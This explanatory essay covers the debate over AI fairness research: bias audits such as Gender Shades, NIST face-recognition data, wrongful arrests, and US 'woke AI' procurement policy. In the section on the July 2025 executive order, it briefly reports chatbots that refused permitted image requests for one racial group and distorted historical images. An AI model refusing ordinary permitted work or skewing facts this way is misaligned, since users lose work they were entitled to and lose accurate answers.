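# How AI Ethics Scholars Defend Fairness Work's Focus on Structural Disadvantage

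## The charge that fairness research takes sides

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats or represents groups of people. A face-recognition program that misreads women's faces more often than men's is biased in this sense, and so is a search engine that returns degrading pages for one ethnic group's name and ordinary pages for another's. Such a difference may not be unjust. People don't object, for example, when breast-cancer software flags far more women than men.

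Researchers often look for algorithmic bias by auditing a system, which means testing it from outside and comparing its results across groups. An auditor can do this without access to the code, by feeding in matched photographs, job applications or search terms and counting the results. The fairness agenda consists of these audits, the research around them and the policy proposals that follow from them. Most of this work has dealt with harm to women, Black people, the poor and other disadvantaged groups, and critics call that choice partisan.

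The usual reason for the choice is structural disadvantage. A group is structurally disadvantaged when laws, institutions and habits, and not only individual prejudice, keep it in a worse position over time. In the mid-twentieth century, for example, American lenders refused mortgages in many Black neighbourhoods. Families there built up less wealth and had less to pass on to their children and grandchildren, who can still be worse off even if today's bankers are not prejudiced against them. A computer system can reproduce this disadvantage without any record of race, because it works with proxies, which are measurable quantities used in place of the ones that matter. If a hospital ranks patients' need for care by what it spent on them last year, people who could not afford to see a doctor will look healthy.

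Many of these scholars also take an intersectional approach, looking at combinations of traits rather than one trait at a time. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). One of Crenshaw's examples was a lawsuit by five Black women against General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, so when it laid people off by seniority, the Black women it had hired since were among the first to lose their jobs. The court found no sex discrimination because General Motors had employed women before 1964, although those women were white. It suggested that the plaintiffs pursue their race claim in a separate suit and would not let them combine the race and sex claims. Crenshaw argued that the law protected Black women only as far as their experience matched that of white women or of Black men.

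Five scholars are central to the dispute. The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru wrote *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit of three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs' error rates were highest for darker-skinned women. Buolamwini, the lead author, founded the Algorithmic Justice League. Gebru later co-led Google's team on ethical AI and then founded an independent research institute. Safiya Noble, a scholar of information studies, wrote *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), about how search engines represent Black women and girls. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin wrote *Race After Technology* (2019), about how apparently neutral technology can deepen racial hierarchy. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks wrote *Automating Inequality* (2018), about automated decisions in public services for poor Americans. All of these works came out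 years before "woke AI" became a political slogan, which critics use for AI systems that they say developers built to promote progressive views on race, gender and related matters.

### Two views of what fairness asks for

Much of the dispute goes back to an older disagreement, which an invented example illustrates. A company hires for technical jobs using a tool that scores applicants on a mathematics test. A hundred people apply from each of two towns. Schools in the first town teach calculus, but schools in the second stop at algebra because they cannot find calculus teachers. The company uses the same pass mark for everyone. Sixty applicants from the first town pass, and thirty from the second.

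On the equal-treatment view, fairness means applying the same rule to everyone regardless of group. The tool is fair if it ignores an applicant's home town and a given score predicts the same job performance wherever the applicant grew up. On this view, the gap of thirty comes from the schools and should be fixed there. Adding points for applicants from the second town would be unfair, since someone with a better mark would lose a job because of where they grew up.

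On the anti-subordination view, fairness means not worsening the lower standing of disadvantaged groups, and reducing it where possible. Its supporters will point out that the tool turns a gap in schooling into a gap in income that the next generation inherits. They will ask whether the job needs calculus on the first day, whether a month of training would do instead, and whether another test would predict performance just as well while passing more people from the second town. Separate pass marks are the most disputed of the possible remedies.

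American lawyers have argued over versions of these two views since at least the 1970s. *Groups and the Equal Protection Clause* (Owen Fiss, 1976) is a well-known statement of the second. The law has elements of both. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer may not use a test that screens out many more Black applicants unless the test relates to the job, even if the employer means no harm. Lawyers call this disparate-impact liability. Under both views, a tool that deducts points for the town itself is unfair. They disagree about cases where everyone has followed the same rule and the results still differ. An audit cannot settle that disagreement because its results, sixty and thirty, are the same whichever view one holds.

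### What the critics argue

Most critics of the fairness agenda start from the equal-treatment view, and they object first to how researchers choose what to measure. An auditor who tests whether a system fails Black women has decided before collecting any data which gap would count as a finding. If a whole field does this for a decade, its journals will contain plenty of documented harm to the groups it examined and very little about anyone else. A reader may then conclude that only those groups are harmed, when researchers did not look for harm to others.

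David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, ran some of the missing comparisons. For *Danger in the Machine* (2023), a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado gave OpenAI's content-moderation system hostile sentences that were identical except for the group they named. The system was more likely to flag a sentence as hateful if it was about women rather than men, or liberals rather than conservatives. This was an ordinary audit, and it found less protection for men and conservatives, groups that the fairness agenda had seldom treated as possible victims.

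Critics also object to inferring wrongdoing from unequal outcomes. The economist Thomas Sowell made the general argument in *Discrimination and Disparities* (2018), a book about social policy, not AI. Sowell noted that among finalists for a national American scholarship who came from families of five children, the eldest outnumbered the other four siblings combined. He argued that if results can differ that much among children with the same parents, race and home, a difference between two groups cannot by itself show that anyone discriminated. President Donald Trump applied similar reasoning to the law in an April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. Trump objected that disparate-impact liability creates a nearly unbeatable presumption of discrimination wherever outcomes differ, even where no rule or intention was discriminatory, and told federal agencies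 to give its enforcement low priority. In the case of the two towns, such a critic would say that the researcher called the gap "bias" before learning what caused it.

Critics see the worst damage in the next step, when developers correct the system. A developer who believes that a gap is an injustice will adjust the system until the gap shrinks, and may have to make it less accurate or harder on somebody else. The fullest official version of this argument is *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that Trump signed on 23 July 2025. It calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) one of the "most pervasive and destructive" of the ideologies that can distort AI, and says DEI "displaces the commitment to truth in favor of preferred outcomes". As evidence, the order describes three incidents without naming the products. One model, a reference to Google's Gemini, changed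 the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders in its pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other races. A third responded that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

Trump's order also gives a broad list of what DEI includes in the context of AI. It covers suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how models represent the races and sexes, and discriminating by race or sex. It also covers a set of ideas, namely critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. The order does not mention Buolamwini, Gebru, Noble, Benjamin or Eubanks. But intersectionality and systemic racism are close to the centre of how these scholars explain their findings, so the charge applies to their explanations as well as to technology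 companies' products. Trump was blunter at the signing, saying, "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025).

### How the charge became federal policy

The change in Washington began before that order, in January 2025, when Trump issued another calling for AI systems free from ideological bias and "engineered social agendas". Soon afterwards the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body for technical standards, rewrote its agreement with outside scientists who work with the US AI Safety Institute. According to Smith (2025), who opposed the change and drew on reporting by Wired, NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these scientists and told them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". In the earlier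 agreement, NIST had encouraged them to identify bias and discrimination in model outputs. In 2026 NIST also renamed the institute's consortium of companies and researchers, which had started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners. The National (2026) reported that the consortium would now focus on innovation and adoption, with six groups on measurement and evaluation.

On 13 March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked sixteen companies that develop or sell AI, including Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, for their communications with the Biden administration. He wanted to learn whether officials had "coerced or colluded" with the companies to censor speech, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The request covered efforts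 to limit "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination", according to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*. Jordan was treating work that companies had presented a few years earlier as a protection for users as possible evidence of censorship. An Associated Press report, published in The Star as *Tech industry tried reducing AI's pervasive bias*, observed that in the White House and Congress "woke AI" had replaced algorithmic discrimination as the problem to fix.

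Both of those news reports appear to be mistaken in referring to subpoenas, which are legally binding demands. In *Letters*, a running list of its correspondence, the House Judiciary Committee describes the sixteen items of 13 March as requests "for information". It marks other items from the same weeks, such as one to Alphabet on 6 March, "Subpoena". A year later, on 16 March 2026, Jordan did write to ten technology companies, including OpenAI and xAI, about subpoenas. The committee gives no subject for those entries, so they may belong to a different inquiry.

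The July 2025 order made the charge part of federal purchasing rules. Agencies may buy a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if it meets two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars models that "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

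Under that last exception, a vendor can satisfy the order's neutrality principle by disclosing such judgments, for instance by sharing the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Trump also wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate AI in the private market, so the order binds companies only as government suppliers. If a vendor breaks the terms and doesn't fix the breach, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

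Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget, issued instructions to agencies on 11 December 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). He repeated the two principles almost word for word but left out "such as DEI". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to write the principles into their purchasing rules and give staff a way to report outputs that violate them. At a minimum, they must ask a vendor for its acceptable-use policy, a technical summary of the model, guidance for users and a channel for complaints. For more sensitive uses, they can ask for the results of bias tests, and Vought's example is pairs of prompts on political topics. A bias test under these instructions can thus be a test for political slant, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru measured errors by skin type and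 gender.

The rules apply first to LLMs, and agencies have to consider whether to extend them to other models. For now, they mostly don't cover the face-analysis and welfare systems that several of the five scholars studied. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to follow the principles there too. Hickok (2026) made a different criticism of the guidance, that it lets vendors evaluate themselves and gives existing contracts little scrutiny.

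In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, softened its version of the policy. It had drafted a standard AI clause around the "unbiased AI principles", but companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected, as *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* reported (Will, 2026). GSA removed most mentions of the principles and the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" from the final version, which took effect on 19 October. Vendors must still make "reasonable efforts" towards accurate and objective answers, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). GSA also capped what a vendor owes for removing a model at 25% of the affected order. The neutrality principle remains mainly as a right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" and a right to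 suspend a model at any time.

By contrast, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, told the armed services on 20 October 2026 that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory, and supplied model contract language for enforcing the principles. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, noted that the services may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. Pressure may also extend beyond procurement. Ludwig (2026), in *Trump's FTC Is Threatening to Punish Big Tech for "Woke AI"*, claimed that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, was moving against models "trained to recognize historical injustices". That wording comes from a left-wing outlet hostile to the policy and is weak evidence of what the commission intends.

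As of December 2026 the order is in force, and vendors face stricter or looser versions of its wording depending on which agency is buying. Neither version is settled, because Vought's guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and the GSA clause is an interim measure. The law firm Wiley explained in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that a formal rulemaking is still to come.

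## What Gender Shades measured, and what it can support

Defenders of the fairness agenda answer the charge of partisanship by saying they study certain groups because those groups suffer more of the harm. Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) is a good test of that answer because companies, critics and a federal agency have all since examined the same issue. The project began in 2016 as Buolamwini's master's thesis at MIT, after she had trouble with face-detection software, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*.

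Gender Shades first examined the photographs that developers used to test their programs. One set, which the US government had released as a geographically diverse benchmark, contained 500 public figures, of whom 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. A program could mislabel all 22 and still score above 95%.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a more balanced set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for having many women in parliament and skin tones towards either end of the range. A dermatologist rated each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin-cancer risk, and Buolamwini and Gebru then merged the six types into "lighter" and "darker". In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through gender-labelling programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese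 company Face++, which answered only "male" or "female". The table gives the percentage of faces each program mislabelled.

| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, and none had an error rate above 0.8% on lighter-skinned men. The photographs were easy to classify because the subjects were cooperative and faced the camera, so Gender Shades predicts higher error rates on everyday pictures.

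The last column shows how an average can hide a group. To get Microsoft's overall rate, multiply each group's share of the portraits by its error rate and add the results:

(21.3% × 20.8%) + (25.0% × 6.0%) + (23.3% × 1.7%) + (30.3% × 0.0%) ≈ 4.4% + 1.5% + 0.4% + 0.0% = 6.3%

Darker-skinned women account for 4.4 of those 6.3 points, or about 70% of the mistakes, though they are a fifth of the sample. The average also depends on who is in the test. In the government benchmark, 59% of the people were lighter-skinned men, and with that mix the same four error rates would average 2.2%. A buyer who saw that figure would not know that the program mislabelled one darker-skinned woman in five.

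Nearly all the darker-skinned people in the sample came from Africa, and the European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits with less variation in pose, so the gap could have come from the photographs. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, whose 437 portraits were comparable in resolution to the European ones and included 91 lighter-skinned people. The gap remained, with Microsoft's program mislabelling 23.8% of the darker-skinned South African women and no other South Africans. Only about 27 of the South Africans were lighter-skinned women, so their error rate of zero is a rough estimate, but the program would have mislabelled about six of them at the rate it did darker-skinned women.

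### Whether skin tone is the cause

Face++ classified darker-skinned men more accurately than any other group, so difficulty with dark skin can't by itself explain its errors. It may have done best on these men because it leaned towards answering "male", since it mislabelled 21.3% of all women and only 0.7% of all men. Buolamwini and Gebru cautioned that skin tone might not be the whole cause, because darker skin may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were scarce in the training photographs.

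Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at IBM, tested this directly in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. They assembled a similar set of 1,204 parliamentary portraits and digitally changed the skin tone while leaving the rest of the face alone. When they lightened the portraits of 212 darker-skinned women by two methods, the output of IBM's program changed from wrong to right for only five women with one method and nine with the other. Of 33 darker-skinned women whom the program had mislabelled, 29 had short hair, but the gap remained when the team cropped out the hair and used other classifiers. The better of these was right about 80% of the time for darker-skinned women and more than 95% of the time for everyone else. The remaining evidence pointed to the shape of the lips, eyes and cheeks, and to makeup, which the classifier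 associated with female faces.

IBM had an interest in the result, but the result fits the caution in the original study. Muthukumar and colleagues did not dispute the gap, and IBM's program still mislabelled 17.5% of the darker-skinned women in their set. Their finding changes the remedy, since brightening photographs would do little and training on a wider range of faces might do more. Given this finding, someone who holds the equal-treatment view can say that the program applied one rule to every face and handled unfamiliar ones badly. On the anti-subordination view, a product that fails mainly one disadvantaged group is a problem whichever feature causes the failures.

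### What the companies changed

Deborah Raji joined Buolamwini to repeat the audit in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions of their systems. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall error also fell at all three companies, and the systems classified lighter-skinned men as accurately as before or slightly more accurately, so the correction did not bring the losses that critics warn of.

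Raji and Buolamwini also tested programs from two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's program mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, and neither mislabelled any lighter-skinned men. The contrast suggests that public naming pushed the first three companies to act, but it does not prove this, because nobody had earlier scores for Amazon or Kairos.

Amazon disputed the results. In AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*, Matt Wood, an Amazon manager responsible for AI, called the research misleading. He argued that facial analysis, which guesses a trait such as gender from one photograph, is separate from facial recognition, which checks whether photographs show the same person. Amazon also complained that the researchers had not made clear what confidence level the program's answer needed to count, and said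 an updated version showed "no difference" in accuracy across ethnicities, as VentureBeat reported. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, sided with Amazon, and its *Note to Press* (2019) accused newspapers of confusing the two technologies.

The complaint about confidence thresholds has some merit. In its own version of the test, IBM counted only answers above 99% confidence and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. But Amazon recommended a 99% threshold for police matching faces, a task Wood himself distinguished from labelling gender.

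Researchers including Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio answered Amazon in an open letter. They wrote that bias in one kind of system is cause for concern in the other, according to Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019). Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon's Rekognition* reported that the signatories also asked Amazon to question whether police should be using its products at all, and that one of them, Anima Anandkumar, had been a principal scientist at Amazon's cloud division.

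### From a wrong label to a wrong match

Wood's distinction is the most serious objection, because police do not arrest people over a wrong gender label. Buolamwini and Gebru did not claim to have tested identification, which they listed as future work. They argued that police can often search for members of a group that rarely appears in developers' test photographs. At least 117 million Americans were in police face-recognition networks, and an investigation of 100 police departments had found that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and to be subjected to face searches. If developers don't check accuracy on the people police search for most, nobody will notice the errors until they cause harm.

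This complicates the claim that fairness work goes where harm has been found. Buolamwini and Gebru did have evidence of errors from a 2012 study led by Brendan Klare, which they cited. It had found that face-recognition systems of the kind American police used were less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. But *Gender Shades* came out a year before the earliest wrongful arrest on the list that civil-liberties lawyers now keep, which took place in February 2019, so it was a warning about such arrests rather than a response to them.

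*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (Qiu, Albiero and colleagues, 2021) tested the link between the two tasks on about 127,000 police mugshots. A face-recognition program can make a false match, by treating two people as one, or miss a match, by failing to recognise the same person in two photographs. Photographs with a wrong gender label were less likely than others to produce a false match, probably because a woman mislabelled as male scores as less similar to most other women. People whose photographs had a mix of right and wrong labels were more likely to have missed matches. Wrongful arrests come from false matches, so Wood was right insofar as the error rates in the 2018 audit do not predict which individuals will be wrongly arrested.

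The open letter was more accurate about differences between groups. In December 2019 NIST reported that most of the 189 face-recognition algorithms it had tested performed differently across demographic groups. When the algorithms compared two photographs, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm, and Black women often had the highest rates.

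The industry replied that errors were rare even where the ratios between groups were large. *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, from the Security Industry Association, cited an algorithm with a false-match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men. A 0.1% rate is reassuring for someone unlocking a phone, which takes a single comparison, but a police search may compare one face with millions. If each comparison carried a 0.1% risk of a false match, a search of a million similar faces would produce about a thousand false matches.

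### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Face recognition has improved a great deal since then. Between 2020 and 2025, the best error rates in NIST's tests fell to about a third of their 2020 level for comparing two good portraits and to about a fifth for searching a mugshot database, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The rate of missed matches now differs relatively little between groups.

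False matches still differ widely between groups. In the March 2025 data, the ten best programs made on average about 23 times as many for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as many for women as for men, and 2.9 times as many for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. At the extremes, the top program confused two West African women over 65 about once in 50 comparisons, and two Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 about once in 15,000. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that each comparison pairs people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, and that a shortage of a group's faces in the training data can cause such differences.

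These ratios may overstate the gap. Birthplace is an imperfect proxy for race, cameras and record-keeping vary by country, and small groups give noisy estimates. Klare, now chief scientist of a face-recognition company, told the Federation of American Scientists that in practice the ratio between racial groups is about 1.5. He has a commercial interest in a low number, though he led the 2012 study that found the disparity. But NIST uses fairly good photographs, and the gap may well be larger with the blurred surveillance images that police often have.

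Some companies have narrowed the gap. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions of eight companies' software and found that Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing had reduced their ratios for region, sex and age, SenseTime's had grown, and the other four had mixed records. In June 2026 NIST's Patrick Grother was still presenting large differences. A chart in his *Face Recognition* (2026) shows a false-alarm rate of one search in 16 for East Asian women and about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men. Given these figures, the claim in Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* that the top-ranked algorithms now show very low differentials needs qualifying. It is roughly true of missed matches and of gender labels on the original portraits, where Qiu and colleagues found Microsoft's and Amazon's programs about 96% and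 97% accurate for darker-skinned women. But the companies may have trained their programs on those portraits, and when tested on mugshots, Amazon's program was right for 92.9% of Black women and 99.5% of white men.

NIST's tests also bear on the critics' complaint that researchers choose in advance whose harm to look for. The agency compared people by age, sex and birthplace, and it found disadvantages, such as those facing older people, that an audit of skin type and gender could not have detected. Boys sometimes do worse than girls. When a program from Clearview AI searched for people photographed as young teenagers ten years earlier, it missed 22.3% of the males and 15.5% of the females, according to Grother. As the critics would expect, the wider search found other disadvantaged groups, but it also confirmed that women and people of African descent face more false matches.

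### The record of wrongful arrests

Sources differ on how many Americans police have wrongly arrested after a face match. A Washington Post investigation had found at least eight by January 2025, according to OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025). The Federation of American Scientists reported at least nine as of March 2026. That spring, Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union named 14, the most recent arrested in August 2025. Most were Black, but at least three were white, including Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma grandmother who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited.

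Fourteen cases are too few to show how much of the racial pattern comes from the software. Police who search for Black suspects more often will wrongly arrest more Black people even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. No one knows the total number of these wrongful arrests, because police seldom disclose that they used face recognition. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests from face matches in the first five years of use, according to the Federation of American Scientists, so wrongful arrests may be rare, or the known cases may be a small sample of many more. Still, the cases show that the harm Buolamwini and Gebru warned about is real.

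They also show how a false match becomes an arrest. Grother explains that investigators often set the program to return a fixed number of candidates, however weak the resemblance. If the culprit isn't in the database, every name on the list is wrong, and a person has to reject them all. In at least seven of the 14 cases, police did get some confirmation, from a witness who picked the suspect out of a photo line-up. But the program had chosen that face because it resembled the culprit's, so the witness was likely to choose it too. This is evidence against some commentators' view that a simple rule requiring further confirmation would remove most of the risk of discrimination. Officers also ignored plain contradictions. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although the woman in the surveillance footage was not pregnant.

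Better software would not have corrected that kind of police work, but procedural rules can help, and they need not mention race. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020. Under a 2024 settlement with him, they may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up. The rule protects every suspect equally, so supporters of the equal-treatment view have no reason to object. Detroit's face searches have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026).

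## Why Noble, Benjamin and Eubanks look to social structure

The programs that Buolamwini and Gebru tested made mistakes, which the companies reduced by releasing new versions. Noble, Benjamin and Eubanks mostly write about systems that may be doing what their designers wanted. They argue that a system can harm a disadvantaged group even if its builders are not prejudiced and its code has no errors. The system may learn from the records of an unequal society, or an institution may aim it at people who are already worse off.

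In an interview with Wakelee-Lynch, in *The Questions For AI*, Noble described how Wall Street firms used statistical models before the 2008 financial crisis to find customers for subprime mortgages, which are expensive loans for people with weak credit. She said the firms weren't specifically looking for Black borrowers. But the models ran on financial data shaped by decades of redlining and of property covenants that barred Black buyers from whole areas, so the losses fell heavily on Black families.

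### Health spending in place of health need

The best measurement of this mechanism came out after the three books. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. The program did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more.

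Obermeyer and colleagues studied the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at one large teaching hospital. The scores predicted costs accurately, in that Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same. But the Black patients were sicker, with an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses at the score where the hospital enrolled people automatically, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting to a doctor. Enrolling patients by illness instead would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%.

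The program thus met the equal-treatment standard for spending but failed it for health. Supporters of either view of fairness can object to it, since equally sick people got different treatment. The hospital was using the scores to decide who needed help, whereas an insurer that only wants to cut its bills might defend spending as the right target.

The researchers worked with the developer on a technical remedy, changing what the program predicted from cost alone to a mixture of cost and health. Black patients had been sicker than white patients with the same score, and the change reduced that gap by 84% in a national set of 3.7 million patients.

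### Noble on search and advertising

In 2011, Noble searched Google for "black girls" while looking for something to do with her stepdaughter and the girl's cousins, and got a page filled with pornography. Noble (2018) gives two explanations in *Algorithms of Oppression*. Google earns its money from advertising, so what commercial interests promote and what the majority clicks on can decide how a minority appears. Pornographers were also selling an old stereotype of Black women as sexually available. Noble told the podcast My Robot Teacher that once the transatlantic slave trade became illegal, slaveholders depended on enslaved women having children, and that the stereotype made this seem natural.

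Noble objected that a 2013 United Nations campaign blamed users for Google's sexist search suggestions and ignored the company that ranks the results. The campaign printed Google's suggested endings for phrases such as "women should", among them "stay at home" and "be slaves", to show how sexist the public still was. It took the simpler view that a search engine reflects its users.

Noble combined the US census categories for race and ethnicity with words such as "girls", "boys", "women" and "men", and read the first page of results closely. She calls the examples in the book "only a handful of illustrative searches" and describes them as a snapshot of 2009 to 2015. They are good evidence of what a child could have found, but they can't show how common such results were across all searches or which part of Google's ranking produced them. Noble had no access to the ranking system, so her advertising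 explanation is an inference from how the company makes money. The wording of web pages may account for part of the pattern. Noble found that "white girls" led to things like white dresses, perhaps because pornographers seldom label white performers by race. That would fit her point about stereotypes without requiring any advertising incentive.

Stronger evidence of a link with advertising came from The Markup (2020), a news site that investigates technology. Its reporters found that Google's tool for suggesting search terms to advertisers offered hundreds of suggestions for "Black girls", "Latina girls" and "Asian girls", most of them pornographic, but none for "White girls". The suggestions for boys of the same three groups were also mainly pornographic, so race seems to have mattered more in this tool than the combination of race and sex. Google appears to have blocked such terms shortly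 after the reporters asked about them.

In a note to *Missed Connections*, Noble (2012) wrote in April 2012 that Google had changed its algorithm and that pornography no longer dominated the results for "black girls". The best-known example in her book was therefore six years out of date when the book appeared, and she had expected this of any study of search. Results for other groups took longer to change. In an interview reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Noble said that results for Latina and Asian girls were still highly sexualised. Google said it had cut explicit results for searches of this kind by 30% in a year, according to Reuters' *Google cuts racy results by 30% for searches like 'Latina teenager'* (2022).

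These corrections weaken the claim that search only mirrors the public, because Google changed the results without waiting for the public to change. They also limit Noble's own explanation, because Google fixed the page while keeping its advertising business. Advertising therefore did not make the result inevitable, though it may have given the company little reason to look for the problem until somebody complained.

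### Benjamin's "New Jim Code"

In *Race After Technology*, Benjamin uses "New Jim Code" for new technologies that reproduce existing inequality while people see them as fairer or more objective than the openly discriminatory systems of the past. The name refers to Jim Crow, the laws that enforced racial segregation in the American South until the 1960s. A reputation for objectivity matters because it makes a technology's decisions harder to challenge. Benjamin distinguishes four forms of the New Jim Code.

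| Form | How it works | An example from the book |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered inequity | The system ranks people in a way that amplifies a social hierarchy | A 2016 beauty contest with AI judges chose 44 winners, nearly all of them white |
| Default discrimination | Designers ignore social divisions, and the system carries them on | Crime-prediction software sends police back to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily |
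| Coded exposure | Technology fails to show some people properly, or exposes them to surveillance | The South African government photographed Black people for apartheid passbooks with a Polaroid camera that had a button for extra flash |
| Technological benevolence | A product that promises to help people extends control over them | Electronic ankle monitors let people out of jail but keep them under watch |

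In the crime-prediction example, police record more offences where they patrol more, the software uses those records to predict where crime will happen, and the next patrols go to the same streets. This feedback loop can run without a prejudiced programmer, and the forecasts will look accurate because officers find offences where they look. The loop is weaker where the software relies on victims' reports rather than arrests. The beauty contest is closer to *Gender Shades*, since the likely cause of its results was a shortage of darker faces in the training photographs.

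Whether an ankle monitor harms someone depends on what would have happened without it. It gives some freedom to a person who would otherwise be in jail, but restricts a person whom a judge would have released anyway. Benjamin's examples show that the second outcome is possible, but not how common it is.

Benjamin told Hesselbein (2025) that she wrote mainly for organisations outside universities, and that naming a harm, such as the surveillance of young people at school, is a first step towards doing something about it. She did not set out to measure how often such harms occur. The term works well for naming harms, but it is hard to test as a theory. A camera that fails to register Black people and a camera that watches them too closely both count as examples, so each case still needs its own evidence.

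### Eubanks on welfare, housing and child protection

Eubanks began her research by interviewing families who used public services. According to Harvard Law School's account of one of her talks, she calls what she found a "digital poorhouse", after the nineteenth-century institutions that took in poor people and judged whether they deserved help.

Eubanks's first case is Indiana, which hired IBM and another company in 2006 to automate applications for food stamps, cash welfare and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The state replaced about 1,500 local caseworkers with online forms and regional call centres, she told NPR. In the first three years it issued a million denials, 54% more than in the previous three. The recession that began in late 2007 may explain part of that rise, because more people applied.

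It does not easily explain the increase in mistakes. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing *Automating Inequality* (2018) in SIAM News, reported that the error rate rose from 5.9% to 19.4% between 2006 and 2008. Under the old system, most errors favoured applicants, with 4.4% of decisions wrongly granting benefits and 1.5% wrongly refusing them. Most of the new errors were wrongful refusals. The call centre lost 283,000 faxed documents, and a family could lose its benefits over a single missing document. Omega Young, one of the people Eubanks writes about, missed an appointment to renew her Medicaid because she was in hospital with cancer. The state cut her off, and she died the day before she won her appeal.

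Davis objected that the failure was almost entirely organisational, since the technology amounted to a website and an ordinary database. He is right that no algorithm in Indiana learned a bias from data. Eubanks attributes the failure to what the state asked for. Its contract treated the speed of the call centres as a key measure of performance, but not the correctness of decisions. Indiana instead blamed IBM and sued the company in 2010 for misleading the state about what it could build. A court awarded the state $78 million in 2017, according to *Let Them Eat Efficiency* in Issues in Science and Technology.

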